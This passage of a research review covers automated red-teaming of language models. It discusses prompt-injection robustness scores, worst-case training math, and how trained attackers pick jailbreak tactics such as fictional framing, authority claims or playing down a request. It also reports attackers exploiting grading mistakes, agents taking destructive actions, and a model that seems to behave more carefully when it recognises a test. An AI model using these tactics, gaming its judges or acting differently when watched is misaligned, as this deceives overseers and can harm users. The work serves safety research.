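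OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rates don't measure how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol already took destructive actions infrequently, and a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks could easily score 0.0%. These tests also can't show whether self-play would help, because OpenAI doesn't describe any trained attacker that searches for ordinary tasks on which an agent causes damage by itself.

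### Where robustness stands in late 2026

Astra, released in September 2026, was also trained against automated attackers. On OpenAI's test of indirect injections from GPT-Red, it resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

An outside test shows a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, which develops red-teaming tools and evaluations, tested the models on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

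The two tests use different measures, but they can be compared roughly by assuming that all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Gray Swan's 8.5% success rate against Astra over 15 attempts then becomes about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times GPT-Red's rate. The same calculation for the older GPT-5.6 Sol gives 2.1%, well below GPT-Red's 3.77%. So GPT-Red's attacks appear to have worked better than Gray Swan's against Sol but worse against Astra. This would be expected if Astra had partly learned to recognise GPT-Red's style, but the scenarios differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Gray Swan's attacks date from April or earlier, before Astra's release, so people who could adapt their attacks to Astra would probably do better.

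Progress has also been uneven across OpenAI's own models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) covers another model in the GPT-6 series, which at that score fails about 14 times as often as Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November and said it had adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after jailbreak resistance got worse, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. If a model behaves more carefully in tests, its scores may overstate its robustness in use.

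OpenAI is difficult to rank against Anthropic and Google. Early in 2026, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic published attack success rates for four separate kinds of agent use, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 had no such breakdown and didn't show the effect of repeated attempts. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in simulated business tasks. PromptArmor is a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its result suggests that no developer has solved the problem.

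Results for Anthropic's models depend heavily on who is attacking. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) recounts that a commissioned test of Claude Code found an attack success rate of 0.00%, but an independent researcher then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The commissioned test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, which is enough to rule out a high failure rate on those scenarios but doesn't put an upper limit on the success rate of a new kind of attack.

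The software developer Simon Willison describes an encouraging result from a public challenge, in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. He thinks the companies' training has made injection attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

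## When does a worst-case distribution favour rare severe failures?

Training against a worst-case distribution can shift a lot of effort onto a one-in-a-million failure, but only if the score rises with the severity of the harm and the failure appears during training. Most of the adversaries described so far don't meet at least one of these conditions. DRO usually uses a loss that doesn't measure harm, many attackers learn from a pass-or-fail score, and no adversary can learn from a failure that never appears in its data or samples.

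### Frequency against severity

The KL-penalised optimum, which DRO adversaries and attackers share, gives a failure a probability proportional to

p · exp(s/τ)

Here p is the failure's probability under the nominal distribution (for an attacker, under its reference model), s is its score, and τ is the temperature. Suppose the score measures severity. A model makes a mild mistake, with severity 1, on one input in ten, and does something much worse on one input in a million. The mild mistake starts out 100,000 times as likely. The two draw equal weight when

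exp((s − 1)/τ) = 100,000

The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so the rare failure needs a severity of 1 + 11.5τ.

| Temperature | Severity at which the rare failure draws equal weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 116 |
| 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.12 |

In an ordinary average, the rare failure would need a severity of 100,000 to contribute as much as the common one. Exponential weighting favours rare failures far more, because the required severity grows only with the logarithm of the failure's rarity. If the failure were another thousand times rarer, the required severity would rise by 6.9τ.

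A pass-or-fail judge removes this effect. Both failures then score 1, so the same factor multiplies both probabilities and the odds stay at 100,000 to 1 at every temperature. Lowering the temperature moves weight from harmless inputs to failures, but not from one failure to another.

GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find the same weakness in reinforcement learning generally. When rewards are equal and the KL penalty is weak, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated, regardless of the algorithm used. Their remedy is to rescale the rewards so that every high-scoring region gets substantial probability. In the example, a bonus of 11.5τ for the rare failure would equalise the odds. But a bonus for rarity goes to every unusual success, including trivial ones and ones that the judge has scored wrongly.

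Something similar happens to classifiers whose loss just counts errors. As mentioned earlier, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that an unrestricted adversary doesn't change which of these classifiers is best. With a KL limit of log 10, an error rate of 1% becomes a worst case of 64%, and 5% becomes 89%. Any error rate of 10% or more becomes 100%. So a model that makes one disastrous error instead of two trivial ones gets a better worst-case score, or the same score if both worst cases are 100%.

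Hu and colleagues show that, with smoother losses, DRO amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its error rate more robust. They are more hopeful about regression, where the training loss is also the loss that matters in use. Training a language model with a graded harm score would be similar to regression in this respect, but it would still be sensitive to outliers.

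### What a KL limit allows

Some versions of DRO fix a limit on the KL divergence instead of a temperature. One might expect such a limit to rule out any distribution that turns a one-in-a-million event into a large share of the total, but it doesn't. Raising an event from probability p to probability q, while leaving everything else in proportion, costs

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

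The table gives the largest share an adversary can put on a single event under a limit of log 10, the threshold Michel and colleagues used to reject distant adversaries. The last column gives the largest share under conditional value at risk at 10%, which averages the worst tenth of the losses.

| Nominal probability of the event | Largest share, KL limit of log 10 | Largest share, conditional value at risk at 10% |
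|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 20% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 million | 15% | 0.00001% |

Conditional value at risk can increase the weight of any event at most tenfold. It increases the weight of the common failure by the same factor, so the rare failure still needs a severity of 100,000 to contribute equally, as it does in an ordinary average. A method described as "worst case" can therefore be no better than average-loss training at balancing these two failures.

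Under the KL limit, the rare failure gets more or less of the permitted share depending on its score. If the two failures are the same as before and all other inputs score 0, the adversary's best distribution is as follows.

| Severity of the rare failure | Weight on the rare failure (%) | Weight on the common failure (%) | Weight on harmless inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pass or fail) | 0.001 | 99.999 | 0 |
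| 2 | 1.1 | 98.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 50.4 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 22.7 | 57.8 |
| 100 | 20.3 | 8.9 | 70.8 |

At a severity of 5, the rare failure already gets about three-quarters of its maximum possible weight. Harmless inputs keep so much weight in the lower rows because increasing the rare failure's weight uses up most of the allowed divergence.

These weights are harder to estimate from small batches. At a temperature of 1 and a severity of 12.5, the rare failure accounts for about 19% of the normalising constant Z, but it would be absent from nearly all the batches that P-DRO uses to estimate Z. Michel and colleagues warn that too short a window leads to underestimates of Z when heavily weighted examples are infrequent. When the failure did appear, its exponential weight of about 270,000 would far outweigh everything else in its batch.

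### Failures that never turn up

Reweighting a dataset can't help with an event that the dataset doesn't contain. A dataset of 25,000 examples, about the size of the smaller collection of tweets used to test P-DRO, has a 97.5% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million event. A dataset would need about three million examples to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

If the event did appear by luck, it would be one example out of 25,000. A KL limit of log 10 would let the adversary put about 29% of its probability on that example. Any limit that allows this much weight on a rare severe failure also allows it on any single mislabelled tweet, and with only one example of each, the adversary cannot tell them apart.

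Testing before release has the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. An evaluation on a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the observed failure rate in such a test is almost always zero, so the test can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The difference could matter a great deal because a deliberate attack or a change in how people use the model can make a rare input common.

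An attacker isn't confined to a dataset, but it learns only from the prompts it samples. A failure contributes nothing to an update until the attacker has triggered it, however high its severity score. Methods that deliberately search for rare events can make finding such failures more likely.

Partial credit can also help if the attacker can approach the failure in steps. Suppose a severe failure requires three unusual features in a prompt, and each appears independently in 1% of the attacker's prompts, so all three appear together in one prompt in a million. With a pass-or-fail judge, the attacker has nothing to learn from until it produces such a prompt. If the defender's answers get somewhat more harmful with each feature, and the score reflects this, the attacker can learn the features one at a time and might need only a few hundred prompts. A graded score won't help if the failure depends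 on one exact phrase and similar prompts get ordinary answers.

Focusing training on the worst outcomes before it has produced enough varied failures can make severe failures more common. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) reports an example from a simulation in which trained agents defend a computer network. When training used conditional value at risk to give the worst outcomes more weight, 9.0% of episodes were catastrophic, compared with 1.5% for a standard agent. Even the average return in the worst tenth of episodes was lower, at −6,509 against −6,226. The paper attributes this to training not yet having accumulated the varied episodes that the weighting relies on.

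An agent with explicit limits on operational harm had no catastrophic episodes in the same simulation, but its return in the worst tenth fell to −9,694. The average of the worst outcomes can evidently get worse even as catastrophes become rarer. These agents were not language models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about red-teaming.

### Scores that measure harm

Accuracy counts a wrong date in a history essay and a wrong drug dose equally. Log loss, the standard training loss for classifiers and language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It is high for confident errors, whether or not they do harm. If a model gives the right date a probability of 0.001 and the right dose a probability of 0.2, the losses are about 6.9 and 1.6. At a temperature of 1, an adversary would multiply the weight of the date example by a factor 200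 times as large as the factor for the dose example.

Attackers have a more natural source of severity scores: a judge's grades of the defender's answers. But many grading scales measure how fully an answer complies with a harmful request. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a five-point rubric as a training reward, with 1 for a refusal or safe answer, 3 for partial or vague help, and 5 for complete, directly usable help. Its examples of a 5 include both a requested slur and requested malware. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) labels its five-point scale as harm, but the scores also depend first on whether the model declines and then on how far it goes along with the request.

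These scales measure how close a response is to full compliance, which is useful for the step-by-step search described above. They don't measure how severe the harm is, so if a request for malware and a request for a slur could both earn a 5, training on these scales would not favour the more dangerous one.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) comes closer to measuring harm itself. It grades responses as negligible, low, moderate or high according to the severity of the content and the likelihood of real-world harm. Training models to answer risky requests as helpfully as safety allows reduced the share of high-severity responses to malicious prompts and raised the share of low-severity ones, a change that a pass-or-fail score could have missed.

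However, the scale is ambiguous for rare severe failures. A response counts as high if the worst possible harm is severe, but as negligible if harm is extremely unlikely, so an answer with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe fits both ratings. An adversary that used the negligible rating would discount the failure for its rarity twice, once in the nominal distribution and once in the score.

Other systems put graded harm into the training objective. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) uses a judge to score a model's reasoning and final response separately, each from 0 to 1, and uses the scores as weights in preference training. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model to rank responses by the severity of the violation. In its ablations, most of the improvement in ranking came from training examples that vary in severity. A correct ranking is enough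 to choose the safer of two answers, but exponential weights also depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

A scale with few grades limits those gaps. If a mild failure scores 2 out of 5 and a catastrophe scores 5, the gap is 3 points, and a failure that is 100,000 times rarer gets equal weight only at a temperature of 0.26 or below. At that temperature, a one-point grading error multiplies an input's weight by about 46. A KL limit of log 10 is less demanding, and with the same three-point gap the adversary would put about 12% of its weight on the rare failure. Even a crude scale could therefore be enough, as long as the judge reserves the top grade for severe harm and rarely gives it by mistake.

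A developer can also do without a severity score by assigning the attacker severe goals, as Wallace and colleagues did when they trained GPT-Red. The developer then decides how often each severe outcome comes up, so its rarity in ordinary use no longer matters. This works well for harms that somebody has thought of, but it doesn't reward the attacker for finding others, and the fixed lists of requests in the co-training systems have the same limitation.

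### Training on the worst responses

Several recent methods account for severity when training the defender, without using an attacker. They build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns from a reward model that predicts people's preferences. A common variant for safety also limits the average harm score. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe outputs can offset toxic ones in that average.

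Their alternative maximises the average reward over the worst responses. Training starts with whole batches, so that the model first learns to produce good text, then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring part of each batch. In tests with GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, the models learned to continue hostile or negative passages in a positive or non-toxic way. The biggest gains over ordinary RLHF came on the most negative and toxic prompts.

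In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this method with different tail sizes on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The table compares models trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of responses. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Average score measured over | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
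| | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Writing positive film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

On the two safety tasks, concentrating on the tail greatly improved the worst responses and didn't hurt the broader average. On film reviews it seems to have hurt performance somewhat, although standard deviations of about 0.25 leave both differences uncertain. Liu, Wu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the tail size as an input, so a hospital could choose a more cautious setting than a fiction writer. This model nearly matched the models trained separately for each setting.

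However, a response in the worst tenth is not rare. Getting one example from the worst millionth would take about a million responses to each prompt. Liu, Wu and colleagues say that no field has a generally accepted way to choose the tail size, and that studies of energy systems typically use between 1% and 10%. They also score harm mainly with automatic models, which the model being trained may learn to exploit.

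In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of harm scores. They sort the scores of the new model and of a reference model, compare them rank by rank, and require the total improvement to reach a minimum. Giving the highest ranks more weight focuses the method on the tail, and conditional value at risk is a special case. In their tests, their models were less harmful than models trained to limit average harm, and about as helpful.

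As written, though, the constraint counts only the ranks where the new model is better. Suppose the new model lowers the harm score by 1 for 99.9% of responses and raises it by 1,000 for the worst 0.1%. With equal weights, the constraint counts an improvement of 0.999 and leaves out the worst responses, even though average harm rises slightly. Weighting the highest ranks more heavily reduces this problem, but only if the samples include responses that severe.

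*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* applies tail measures to preference training, where a model earns reward by beating another model's answers. An average win rate can't distinguish a model that occasionally does something catastrophic from one that never does. In the paper's experiments, optimising a risk measure instead improved safety on types of harm left out of training, without significantly lowering the ordinary win rate. But a win probability can't fall below zero, so if a safe answer beats both a rude answer and instructions for a weapon almost every time, the two bad answers get about the same score, as they would from a pass-or-fail judge.

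Schwarzer and Niekum observe that a model's scores on common inputs may be a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, so they fine-tune the model to make its riskiest responses to a small sample of inputs a better guide to its worst responses in a much larger set. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training to minimise risk directly, but changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much. The larger set must still include some of the rare inputs during training, because the model can't learn to handle them predictably if none appears.

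## Do trained attackers keep finding new failures or repeat a few?

Trained attackers tend to settle on a few tactics that work. Training the defender at the same time slows this, and several remedies reduce it. But most of the evidence is about different ways of asking for known kinds of harm, and some of the failures attackers find are only mistakes by the judge.

### Counting tactics in Self-RedTeam

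Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. They took about 250 attacks from each attacker near the end of training, all written from the same seeds. They then gave GPT-4o each seed, its rewrite, and definitions of 35 tactics, and used it to label the rewrite's main tactic.

The attacker with a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, embedding the request in a detailed narrative. With self-play, 29.8% of attacks played down the request, 27.6% used a narrative, and 24.4% only implied the harm. Liu and colleagues summarise such shares as an effective number of tactics:

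2^H, where H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

and pₖ is the share of attacks that use tactic k. The result is 5 if the attacks are spread evenly over five tactics, and it approaches 1 as a single tactic takes over. It was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play.

The difference is large, but five tactics still made up about 99% of the self-play attacks, so the attacker hardly used the other 30. On benign seeds alone, the gap was smaller, at 3.3 against 4.9.

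The list of tactics comes from WildTeaming, an earlier project that collected them from real users' conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o would have had to label any new tactic as one already on the list, so the count can't show that an attacker invented anything. The sample also included failed attacks. The defender's responses were almost always harmless by that stage of self-play, so few of these varied attacks can have produced a harmful response.

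### What embeddings and perplexity add

Liu and colleagues also measured diversity using sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. By this measure, the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of the attacker trained against a fixed defender, but only about 4% more diverse than an untrained model's. Self-play seems mainly to have preserved variety the model already had.

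Embeddings are a poor guide to tactics, however. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the embedding similarity of attack prompts, where 1 means identical. Prompts that made the same request with different tactics averaged between 0.55 and 0.65, while prompts that used the same tactic for different requests averaged only 0.35 to 0.40, so the embeddings mostly reflected the topic. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker with a fixed defender turned many unrelated seeds into requests about disinformation campaigns, which probably explains part of its low diversity score.

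The perplexity result is harder to interpret. The untrained model's perplexity was 24.74 on the self-play attacks, compared with a baseline of 8.62. (The paper's main text attributes the baseline to the attacker with a fixed defender, but the appendix attributes it to the untrained model.) Liu and colleagues take the increase as evidence of new strategies. The increase shows that the attacks were unusual text for that model, but an attacker that repeated one strange template would also produce high perplexity.

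### Whether co-training prevents narrowing

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that GRPO tends to reduce the variety of AdvGRPO's attacks, even though the defender trains alongside the attacker. They stopped training the defender once the attacker's reward levelled off, partly because further training risked overfitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

They suggest this narrowness may explain why the defender still failed on about 24% of DAN prompts but on under 2% of WildGuardTest. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a second defender against more varied attacks. AdvGame's Llama defender also did badly on DAN after training with DPO, so GRPO can't be the only cause of the weakness.

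*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the narrowing in three co-training runs. It measured spread as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, which avoids the problem with topics. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the attackers kept between 61% and 63% of their original spread. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

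Part of this loss occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the retained spread to between 68% and 72%.

The runs also show that embedding spread and tactic counts can lead to different conclusions about attack diversity. Two runs lost nearly the same amount of embedding spread, but at the last update, 79% of successful attacks in one used a hypothetical or fictional framing, compared with 32% in the other, where three other tactics also had substantial shares.

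In the follow-up, Tava compared co-training, training against a frozen defender, and co-training at half the attacker's learning rate. Tava ran each version once and measured all the success rates below against the untrained defender.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread retained after 12 updates (%) | 89 | 50 | 100 |
| Spread retained after 24 updates (%) | 55 | 52 | 71 |
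| Attack success rate after 12 updates (%) | 50 | 61 | 16 |
| Attack success rate after 24 updates (%) | 84 | 67 | 53 |

Co-training delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Slower learning alone doesn't explain the delay, because the co-trained attacker kept more of its spread even when the two attackers had similar success rates. At success rates between 40% and 50%, it retained 93% of its spread, while the attacker trained against a frozen defender retained 68%. Above 70%, the difference almost disappeared.

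The attacker was rewarded only for success, which favored repetition. A new attack that resembled one of the previous round's successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than one that resembled a failure. By the end, more than 80% of the co-trained attacker's prompts began with the same four words. A measure of overlap between three-word phrases barely changed, so it would not have revealed this narrowing.

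Self-RedTeam may have kept its variety because its defender learned to resist nearly all attacks, so repeating old ones stopped working. Tava's defender trained only briefly in each round. Around 60% of the co-trained attacker's prompts still worked on it at the end, so the attacker was under little pressure to change.

Private reasoning also seems to matter, although Liu and colleagues attribute the variety to co-evolution rather than to any one ingredient of the training. When they removed the attacker's private reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all, even less diverse than those of the attacker with a fixed defender. The co-trained attackers in AdvGRPO and in Tava's experiments wrote their prompts without such reasoning. Self-RedTeam also drew on thousands of seeds, while Tava's attacker practised on the same 96 requests throughout.

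### Random wording is not enough

One remedy for repeated attacks is to make the attacker's choice of words more random. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this against a frozen GPT-4.1 defender. An entropy bonus rewarded uncertainty in the first five tokens whenever the attacker became too predictable. The other method, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescaled each token's contribution to an update so that overall randomness stayed about the same.

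| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |

With no remedy or with OPEFO, the attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the entropy bonus, it also used screenplays, documentaries and training courses, but it still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent.

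This is unsurprising because an attacker can introduce the same novel in thousands of ways, making the wording more random without changing the tactic. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports the same problem with diversity rewards for prompt injection. Attackers earned these rewards by rewording a few strategies, and their coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped growing.

### Rewarding a different tactic

A more direct remedy is to reward the choice of tactic. Song and colleagues do this in CoFiBreak, which trains an attacker for conversations of several turns. A language model labels the tactics in each turn. For an attack that uses a single tactic k, the reward for variety is

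−log p̄ₖ

where p̄ₖ is the tactic's average share among the effective attacks on the same request. Suppose seven of eight such attacks use fiction and one claims authority. The fictional attacks each get 0.13 and the other gets 2.08. Only attacks that pass a threshold for effectiveness can earn this reward, so the attacker can't profit from being different but useless.

A second reward discourages reusing the same personas and formats. It compares embeddings after removing the part that identifies the harmful request, which deals with the topic problem described above.

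CoFiBreak found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful tactics against three leading models as the strongest earlier attackers did. Song and colleagues counted these tactics using a different list from the one used in training, so the attacker hadn't simply learned to satisfy its own labels. With ten attempts per request, it also succeeded on 98.8% of AdvBench requests against the Llama model it trained against and 71.0% against Claude Opus 4.6, which it didn't attack in training.

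A fixed list still limits what the attacker can be rewarded for. *PIPETTE* instead keeps a dictionary of strategies that changes during training, and rewards attacks that the dictionary doesn't yet cover, which could include tactics that nobody listed in advance.

Diversity terms can also destabilise training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, adding a diversity term slightly reduced success on familiar goals but improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals. But adding it to the settings that had worked best without it made training collapse.

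### Several defenders, or a different kind of sampler

Attackers in self-play with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues changed the opponents instead of the reward. They trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses.

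All nine defenders were frozen, so variety among opponents apparently helps even when none of them is learning. But the test doesn't show how many tactics the attacker had for any one defender, because an attacker with only one tactic for each defender would also produce attacks that don't transfer. Wallace and colleagues describe the final GPT-Red as strongly diverse even within a single scenario, but they base this on reading its attacks and give no count.

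GFlowNets, the samplers that Lee and colleagues used, address the incentive itself, because their training objective favors keeping a second tactic that works as well as the first. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) still uses this approach, and begins with supervised training on successful attacks before the model starts to explore. This should make early successes easier to find, but it also starts the search from attacks that people already know.

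CoFiBreak has the clearest evidence of the three approaches, because its main result is a count of tactics that worked. That doesn't show it would beat a GFlowNet or a population of defenders under the same conditions. The approaches could be combined, since a reward for unusual tactics can be used with any number of defenders.

### How many of the failures are real?

An attacker's reward depends on the judge's verdict, so the attacker can gain reward by exploiting a mistake in the judge or an ambiguity in the rules. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often did this in chat tasks. In one task, the defender's instructions prohibited emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

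In another task, the defender had to classify the attacker's message by the first car brand it contained. The attacker put "Audi" in a section labelled as a database row and "BMW" in a section labelled as the attacker's message. The defender chose BMW. The grader counted this as a failure, though the defender's reading of the instruction was arguably reasonable. The attacker also found real but harmless errors, such as mismatched brackets in a data structure nested 50 levels deep.

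Attackers can also supply the harmful material themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this especially common in multi-turn attacks. In GPT-Red's training, the system rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The defender's reply to such a jailbreak might look harmful to a judge, but it would tell the user nothing substantially new.

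A third problem is drift from the assigned goal. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker with a fixed defender kept the seed's class, harmful or benign, in only about 60% of its rewrites. Even this check is lenient, because an attacker could replace one harmful topic with another and still pass. AdvGRPO's prompt score is stricter:

f(c + h)/200

where f measures faithfulness to the goal, c measures use of the assigned strategy and h measures coherence, each from 0 to 10. A prompt with full marks for strategy and coherence but 1 for faithfulness scores only 0.1.

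The problem can be large. Beutel and colleagues' attacker nearly always drew unsafe answers, but never the kind its goals specified. Tava's results depend on a single classifier, with no human audit. Liu and colleagues did check their defender with other judges. For example, when judged by the HarmBench classifier, the success rate of PAIR, an existing attack method, fell from 30.5% to 18.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. This supports the claim that the defender improved, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks the defender trained on were real failures.

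Mislabelled examples mislead DRO adversaries in a similar way, but the label-noise experiment scattered the wrong labels at random, which made them hard for a learned adversary to single out. A judge's mistakes often follow a pattern. Once an attacker discovers that Chinese text triggers the symbol check, it can use Chinese text in every similar task. Limiting the attacker's capacity would not help much, because the pattern is so simple. Training on these false failures could also teach the defender unwanted behavior, such as refusing to answer in Chinese.

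### Why variety does not show rarity

Liu, Bullwinkel, Wallace and their colleagues report how often attacks succeed, which depends on what the attacker chooses to write. They don't measure how often the failures their attackers find would occur in ordinary use. GPT-Red's training rejects jailbreaks that don't resemble plausible user conversations, but a plausible conversation can still be extremely rare.

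The results also don't show whether new tactics led to more severe harm than old ones. Self-RedTeam's judge only labels responses as harmful or not. AdvGRPO and GPT-Red use some graded harm scores in training, but their published results are mainly success rates.

In the chatbot experiments, a tactic is a way to elicit a harm from an existing list. Asking for help with identity theft for a novel, for a screenplay, or by claiming authority counts as three tactics, but the harm is the same. An attacker with more varied tactics also doesn't necessarily find rarer failures. Suppose one attacker finds five tactics that each appear in one of every thousand real conversations, while a less varied attacker finds only a single phrase that appears in one of every billion. The less varied attacker has found the rarer failure.

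Perplexity comes closest to measuring rarity. In Self-RedTeam, it rose from 8.62 to 24.74, which would make a 20-token prompt roughly a billion times less likely under the untrained model. But that model doesn't estimate how likely users are to write the prompt. And a failure's frequency is the total probability of all the inputs that cause it, including those the attacker never wrote, which may be much more common.

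## How can rare severe failures be found and their frequency estimated?

An attacker needs only one prompt to prove that a failure exists, but that prompt doesn't show how often, if ever, the failure will happen in ordinary use. Some methods estimate a failure's probability without finding any input that causes it.

A failure can be rare in two ways. The model may fail every time on a prompt that hardly anyone writes, or it may fail once in 10,000 responses to a prompt that many people write. The overall failure rate combines both:

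P(failure) = Σ p(x) f(x)

where p(x) is the nominal probability of input x and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on it. Several of the studies below deal with only one of the two.

### Importance sampling

Ordinary testing draws inputs from p and usually sees no rare failures at all. Importance sampling draws them from a different distribution q, the proposal, which makes failures common. It then corrects for the exaggeration:

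estimate = (1/n) Σ cᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of draws, and cᵢ is 1 if the model failed on draw i and 0 otherwise. P-DRO uses the same identity in the other direction, weighting real data by q/p to calculate the loss under its adversary.

Suppose an agent has two kinds of failure. In every 100,000 uses, kind A happens once and kind B happens 4 times, so the true failure rate is 0.00005. A test of 1,000 ordinary uses has a 95% chance of finding neither.

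If a proposal draws each kind a quarter of the time, each A has a weight of 0.00001/0.25 = 0.00004, and each B has a weight of 0.00016. 1,000 draws will include about 250 of each, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct 0.00005. The typical error is about 4%. Ordinary testing would need around 12 million uses to be as precise.

The result depends on what the proposal covers.

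| Share of draws that are A | Share of draws that are B | Estimate from 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | About 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0% | About 0.00001 |
| 50% | 0.001% | About 0.00001 in 99% of runs, about 0.004 in most of the rest |

In the second row, the proposal never draws B, so the estimate leaves out four-fifths of the failures. In the third row, the proposal can draw B but almost never does. When it does, B's weight of 4 makes the estimate 80 times too high. The average over very many runs is correct, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is one-fifth of the true value. Repeating the test a few times wouldn't reveal the problem, because the estimates would differ by only a few percent.

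If each input either always or never causes a failure, the best proposal is p restricted to the failures. Every draw would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so one draw would be enough to estimate it. Building this proposal requires knowing where all the failures are, so practical methods approximate it.

### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) presented an early way of learning such a proposal. They tested agents that drove a simulated car, which failed by hitting a wall, and agents that kept a simulated human body standing, which failed by falling over. A typical humanoid agent finished training after 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000, far too rarely to train a network to predict its falls.

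Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those failures to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training, then applied it to the finished agent. The predictions can be useful even if they get the overall failure rate wrong, because the search depends only on which situations are riskier. But the method works only if the earlier versions fail in situations similar to those where the finished agent fails.

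To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions from the nominal distribution and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, drawing each condition in proportion to its nominal probability times the square root of its predicted risk. The square root keeps the sampling from neglecting conditions that cause only occasional failures. If two conditions are equally probable under the nominal distribution, one with a predicted risk of 1% is sampled a tenth as often as one with a predicted risk of 100%, instead of a hundredth as often.

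| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

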